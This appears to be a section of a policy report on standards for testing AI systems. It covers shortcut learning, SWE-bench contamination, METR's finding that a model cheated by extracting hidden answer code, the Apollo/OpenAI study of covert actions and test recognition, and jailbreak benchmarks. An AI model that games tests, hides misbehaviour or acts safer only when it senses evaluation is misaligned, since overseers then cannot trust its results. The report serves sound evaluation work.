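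A local test, like any test drawn from the training distribution, can reward a model for using a shortcut. Inside Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time. The two departments used machines from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Predicting pneumonia from the department alone would have given an AUC of only 0.51 there, since few of the X-rays came from the emergency department. But if a hospital took half its X-rays in intensive care, where 40% showed pneumonia, and half in a clinic where 5% did, the department alone would give an AUC of 0.75. A model that relied on this shortcut would score well on that hospital's own X-rays, but its accuracy could fall if a scanner were moved to another department.

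Many hospitals would also struggle to do this testing. Where 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, staff would have to search about 14,000 of them to find 140 cases, and repeat the search for each test. Replacing external validation would move this work from the manufacturer, who can do it once for all customers, to every customer, including the smallest.

The case for local validation is therefore strong only if it adds to the manufacturer's testing rather than replacing it. A standard could require the manufacturer to test at several hospitals that supplied no training data, publish the results from each, and list the cues it examined. Each buyer would then run a smaller check on its own patients, using its intended threshold, before putting the product into use. It would repeat the check after any change that could create or break a shortcut, such as a new scanner, a retrained model or a different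 rule about who gets an X-ray.

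## Language models: flawed tests, cheating and resistance to misuse

All three properties are harder to specify for a general-purpose language model, because its developer does not know in advance what a user will want it to do. The same model drafts contracts, repairs software and answers medical questions. The maker of a chest X-ray model, by contrast, can state what it is for and list the hospitals where it should work.

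To test generalisation, a tester needs questions that were not in the model's training data. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, so a tester who takes questions from a website can rarely rule out that the training data included them, along with their answers. Researchers call this problem contamination. To test for shortcuts, a tester needs a written statement of the evidence or method that the system should use, which is hard to write for a programming task that may have a dozen acceptable solutions.

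An attack test on an image classifier assumes that the attacker can change each pixel only slightly and that the image's correct label stays the same. By contrast, an attacker who wants a language model's help with a crime can word the request in any way, and may be a paying customer. The model's answer counts as wrong if it breaks a written rule.

Much of the difficulty disappears once a company builds a product with a stated purpose. A product that uses a language model to rank job applicants, for example, falls under Article 15 of the AI Act, and the company can test it on applications to an employer that supplied no data. Testing the general model itself is harder.

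### A coding test that the models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair. Automatic tests, which the model does not see, determine whether it has succeeded. From August 2024 developers routinely reported their models' scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting them.

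OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems, with at least six software engineers reviewing each, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a function name that was not in the description. In 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. These percentages do not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the 500, and there may be more among those OpenAI did not audit.

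The second fault was contamination. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. For those problems, the score is closer to a measure of performance on training data than to a test of generalisation.

A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure real improvement. A model that remembered the answers could still score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible, and in one case its written reasoning showed that it knew the required name from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous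 six months.

Flawed tests reject good repairs and make a model look worse than it is, while contamination makes it look better. Because these errors push the score in opposite directions, a contaminated score from flawed tests is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the model's ability. By contrast, when an attack test on an image classifier misses a harmful alteration, the score can still serve as an upper limit on robust accuracy.

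Knowing the release notes of popular software is a real skill for a customer who works on that software, since programmers use them too. But a bank with its own private code is in the same position as the second weld factory, and it can learn little from a score earned partly from memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that set as well. European standards take years to develop, so if a standard named a particular coding benchmark, developers would probably have abandoned that benchmark by the time the standard was published.

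### Three scores for one model

METR, a non-profit research group, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need for them. Its main figure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this figure does not measure how long the model can keep running.

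In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
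|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

An invented example shows how one set of attempts can produce such different figures. A model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each length.

| Length of task | Solved properly | Cheated | Failed | Success rate, cheating as failure | Success rate, cheating left out | Success rate, cheating as success |
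|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 | 0 | 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 14 | 2 | 4 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 8 | 8 | 4 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 2 | 14 | 4 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50% at a task length of about 10 hours (joining the points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale). If the tester leaves out attempts that involved cheating, it falls to 50% at 32 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate stays above 50%, and the tester can report only that the horizon is beyond 64 hours.

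The middle figure is the least reliable of the three. It depends on the six remaining attempts at the longest tasks. Two of those succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 4% to 78%. The figure is probably also too high. If the model mostly cheats when it is stuck, leaving out the attempts where it cheated removes the ones it would have failed.

Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the measurement is for. A customer who wants software repaired should count it as failure, because a program that only passes its tests is no use to them. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous could underestimate it by applying the same rule, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the work properly. A standard therefore has to state the purpose of the measurement before the scoring rule.

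METR called none of its three figures robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR also thinks that a model's instructions and the exact wording of a task can affect how often the model cheats. Two laboratories would need to use identical wording to get comparable scores.

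This kind of cheating is a shortcut because the answer hidden in a test environment won't be there when a customer gives the model a real task, much as site B has no bright lamp. The weld classifier learned its cue from its training photographs, but a language model can find a new one during the test. A tester therefore cannot list all such cues beforehand and has to read through what the model did. Any cheating the tester misses is counted as a success.

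### When the model recognises the test

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had published a study of how such awareness affects test results. They trained models to follow a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly in a test. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions across the tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of this, and more when they made it less aware. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

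Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $m_T$ when it thinks somebody is testing it and at a rate $m_U$ otherwise. If it recognises a share $r$ of the test cases, the tester measures

$$m=r\,m_T+(1-r)\,m_U.$$

With $m_T=0.1\%$ and $m_U=5\%$, a model that recognises half of the test cases as tests has a measured rate of 2.55%, and a successor that recognises 90% has a measured rate of 0.59%. The successor's measured rate is about four times lower, but if neither model suspects a test in ordinary use, both misbehave 5% of the time there. Adding test cases would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 0.59% more precise.

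The calculations in the aviation section assumed that test data come from the same distribution as data in use. For a model that recognises tests, being tested is itself a difference between the two. Test recognition is the purest form of the shortcut problem, because the cue is present in every test and absent from every real case. As with other shortcuts, the remedy is to break the link between the cue and the test. A tester can build cases from records of real use. A tester can also change the model's belief about being tested, as Apollo and OpenAI did, and report how much its behaviour changes. Counting how often a model mentions a test is a weaker check, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

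METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. If future models misbehave much less in tests, METR may become more concerned, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

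### Four documents on resisting attack and misuse

"Jailbreak" commonly means a prompt intended to make a model break its own rules. Drafters have dealt with jailbreaks and other attacks in different ways, as four documents show.

The only European standard among them is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It requires developers and operators to design AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Its definition of an adversarial attack is broader than the one in the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, because it is based on the attack's aim and does not limit the size of an alteration. As part of a security assessment, developers must also test every system they release.

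An auditor can check that these tests took place, but ETSI gives no metric or pass mark, and it recommends but does not require independent testers. ETSI concedes that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk even after operators apply controls. This is realistic, but it makes it unclear when a system has "withstood" an attack. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for help with assessment. EN 304 223 is a European standard, but that alone does not give it a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

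The US standards institute NIST published a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge and by the stage of the system's life when they occur, and it covers generative models separately. The taxonomy sets no requirements, but a laboratory can use its vocabulary to write a threat model that another laboratory will understand. ETSI's list of references, dated December 2025, still includes the 2023 edition.

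MLCommons, an industry-led association that develops AI benchmarks, built the AILuminate safety benchmark (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). It sends a chatbot prompts in 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad financial advice. Other language models judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and people check a small share of the judgements. The chatbot gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons has since added a draft benchmark for jailbreaks (version 0.5), which uses the same hazards and grades but alters the prompts with attacks it keeps secret.

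The fourth document is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) in force since November 2025. It covers generative AI services offered to the public and supports the official procedure for registering them. It is the only one of the four with a pass mark, which requires at least 90% of a service's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks.

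| | ETSI EN 304 223 | NIST AI 100-2 | AILuminate jailbreak benchmark | GB/T 45654 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Withstands attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | None required; supplies terms | Gives safe answers under attack | Gives safe answers; refuses only what it should |
| Domain | AI systems in general; developers and operators identify the threats | Types of attack and attacker | Single prompts in English, 12 hazards | 31 risks, in every language and medium the service offers |
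| Test procedure | Security testing, method left open | None | 1,200 prompts, with and without secret attacks | Random samples from question banks |
| Metric | None | None | Fall in the share of safe answers | Share of safe answers; two refusal rates |
| Acceptance threshold | None | None | Grades, but no pass mark | 90% safe; at least 95% and at most 5% refused |

The ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing may eventually supply some of the missing procedures. It includes published or planned parts on general testing, red-team testing and assessing systems that produce text from prompts. Judging by their titles, these parts concern methods more than pass marks.

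### What the AILuminate grades measure

The jailbreak benchmark's main metric is the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's share of safe answers to ordinary prompts and its share under attack. In *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, MLCommons tested 39 language models and found an average fall of about 20 points. Under attack, 35 of the 39 got a lower grade, and none got better than "Good". The results do not name the models, so a buyer cannot use them to choose a product.

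Like other limits on how far performance may fall, the gap favours a model that was bad from the start. A chatbot that gives 50% safe answers normally and 48% under attack has a gap of 2 points, whereas one that falls from 99% to 89% has a gap of 10 points but is much safer in both conditions. The ordinary prompts come from a public demonstration set, according to MLCommons, so a developer could raise a model's ordinary score by training it to refuse exactly those prompts. The gap would then widen if the model still failed under attack. MLCommons avoids part of this problem by also grading each model on its answers under attack.

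Grades are relative to a reference system, so "Good" means roughly as safe as the reference. The results page puts the grade boundaries at 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which must be shares of unsafe answers, since lower is better. A "Good" system may therefore give an unsafe answer to more than one prompt in five. Relative grading suits a market in which everyone is still learning, but a regulator would have to decide separately whether the reference is safe enough.

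The judge is the other weak point. MLCommons reports that it wrongly passes 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly condemns 29.7% of safe ones, if "false safe" and "false unsafe" rates have their usual meaning. Write $v$ for the true share of unsafe answers, and $a$ and $b$ for these two error rates. The measured share is then

$$q=(1-a)\,v+b\,(1-v).$$

At the judge's published error rates, a perfectly safe model ($v=0$) would have 29.7% of its answers marked unsafe and get the second-lowest grade, "Fair". Yet three systems got "Very Good" on the ordinary prompts, which requires less than 7.7% of answers to be marked unsafe. The judge must have made far fewer errors on their answers than the published rates imply, perhaps because MLCommons measured those rates on harder examples.

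By the same formula, if the judge's error rates are equal for ordinary prompts and attacks, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-a-b$. With the published rates this factor is 0.53, so a true fall of 20 points would appear as about 11. If the attacks also make answers harder to judge, the measured gap could be too large or too small. A standard that relies on an automatic judge should require its error rates to be measured on a sample of answers from the test in question, separately for ordinary prompts and attacks. MLCommons considers the present rates unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

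MLCommons is unusually open about such problems. While producing an earlier safety benchmark, its developers listed the faults that could give people a false sense of safety, together with any remedies they had found. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) grew out of that list. A standard could require the maintainers of any test it relies on to keep a similar list.

### How a service passes the Chinese test

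Anyone who claims to follow the Chinese standard must meet its 90% rule, but the test procedure is in an appendix "for reference". The tester builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, draws at least 1,000 at random, and has both people and software check the answers. The tester also builds a bank of at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and draws at least 300 from each. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

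The pair of refusal rates is the best idea in the document, because without the second limit a chatbot that refused everything would pass. The samples are also large enough to be informative. A service with a true rate of 88% safe answers would pass a 1,000-question test only about 3% of the time. The refusal test is less strict, because a service that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse would still pass about 10% of the time.

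The test's weakness is that it averages results across all risks. If the bank has 2,000 questions and the minimum of 50 on a particular risk, a sample of 1,000 contains about 25 of them. The service may give 100 unsafe answers and still pass, so it could fail every question on three such risks and about 25 questions on others. A separate limit for each risk, like the FIDO Alliance's limit for each kind of fake, would prevent this, although the tester would need many more questions per risk.

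Developers may also train a model on the questions used to test it. The standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it does not require this bank to be separate from the one used in the safety assessment. If a provider uses the same bank for both, the assessment measures the model's error on questions it was trained on.

A pass is also evidence only about the risks that the standard lists. These include discrimination, infringement of privacy, the promotion of violence, incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. The questions that a service must not refuse include some on China's political system and history. A buyer outside China could adopt the standard's arithmetic but would need a different list of risks.

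The standard is much weaker on deliberate attacks than on ordinary questions, because it sets a performance requirement for ordinary use but only a process requirement for attacks. Providers must monitor what users type to prevent malicious inputs, and the assessor checks this by reading the providers' documents. No part of the test measures how often attacks succeed. The standard's American translators, at Georgetown University, also question how far the authorities can enforce its stricter rules in such a competitive industry.

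Even the tests that include attacks use a fixed set. Language-model defences that passed fixed tests have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt their methods, as happened earlier with image classifiers. A laboratory should therefore be able to fail a product on its score against a fixed set of attacks, but not certify it as resistant on that basis. To make a stronger claim, the laboratory would have to let skilled people attack the model for a stated time, and it could use the attack-potential scale from biometrics to describe their effort.

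### The European duties on general-purpose models

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, so it does not cover a general-purpose model on its own. The Act has separate rules for these models, which began to apply in August 2025. Providers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations is in this category.

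Providers of those models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, carry out and document adversarial testing, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The first duty depends on standardised protocols, which hardly exist yet. As in Article 15, the law sets no metric or threshold.

Until there is a harmonised standard, providers can rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories define their own criteria for an acceptable level of risk and have to justify them. Under the code, they should also address test recognition by minimising the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately doing badly. That is a sensible aim, but there is no test to establish when a provider has met it.

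These duties concern severe, society-wide risks. They would not help the company that ranks job applicants, which still has to show that its own product is accurate and robust. The model's provider can tell the company about known weaknesses, but only the company knows which applications its product will receive.

### Can a public test stay valid?

Anyone can check the questions in a public test, repeat the result and compare products. But developers can also train on the test, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain it. How much this matters depends on what the test measures. The FIDO Alliance tells vendors how to make the fakes it tests with, and a pass is still useful evidence about those fakes because attackers use the same ones. A coding test has no such value once the model knows the answers, because customers need it to repair faults other than the 500 in the test.

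Another option is to keep test questions secret. AILuminate has both practice prompts and hidden ones, so its results can be checked for overfitting. If a model gives safe answers to 95% of 1,000 practice prompts but only 90% of 1,000 hidden ones, and the two sets are equally hard, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is an estimate of the generalisation gap.

But secrecy makes faults harder to find. OpenAI's engineers had to read the SWE-bench tests to discover that they rejected correct repairs. A secret set with the same defects might fail good products for years. The questions can also leak to the developer. A tester who uses the developer's online service sends it every question, so the contract has to forbid the developer to keep the questions, or the tester has to run the model elsewhere.

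Another option is to renew the questions. The Chinese standard suggests updating the question banks at least once a month but doesn't say how many questions must change, so replacing one would be enough. Producing good questions takes a lot of work. For the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates, and at least 82 of the 500 were still flawed. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks with trained human graders, an approach it calls "resource-intensive".

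New questions also make results from different years hard to compare. A drop from 92% to 88% may mean that the model got worse or that the questions got harder. Running a fixed reference system on every new set helps, because the change in its score shows how much harder the questions have become. This works only if the reference system has not seen any of the questions and the difficulty rises equally for all systems.

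Developers update language models often, so a certificate for last month's version is weak evidence about this month's. In January 2026, ETSI published TS 104 008, a specification for continuous conformity assessment, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment*. Repeated assessment suits products that change often, but it uses up secret test questions faster.

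A third possibility is to rely less on a fixed set of questions and more on the testers. An accreditation body would check their competence and independence, as happens with laboratories in other industries, and the testers would adapt their methods to each model. Only this approach, of the three, can deal with adaptive attacks and unforeseen cheating. It costs more per product, and two teams may reach different results.

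Keeping evaluators independent is also difficult. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, which helped it understand the model's behaviour. In exchange, it signed a confidentiality agreement under which OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR states that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. An accreditation scheme could remove that right while protecting trade secrets, for instance by letting a regulator decide disputes about what to publish.

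A standard could combine these methods by publishing the procedure, the scoring rules and some practice questions, while an accredited tester keeps the remaining questions secret. The tester would publish each set of questions after retiring it so that outsiders could look for faults. They would find some faults after products had already passed or failed because of them, so the scheme would also need a way to correct old results.
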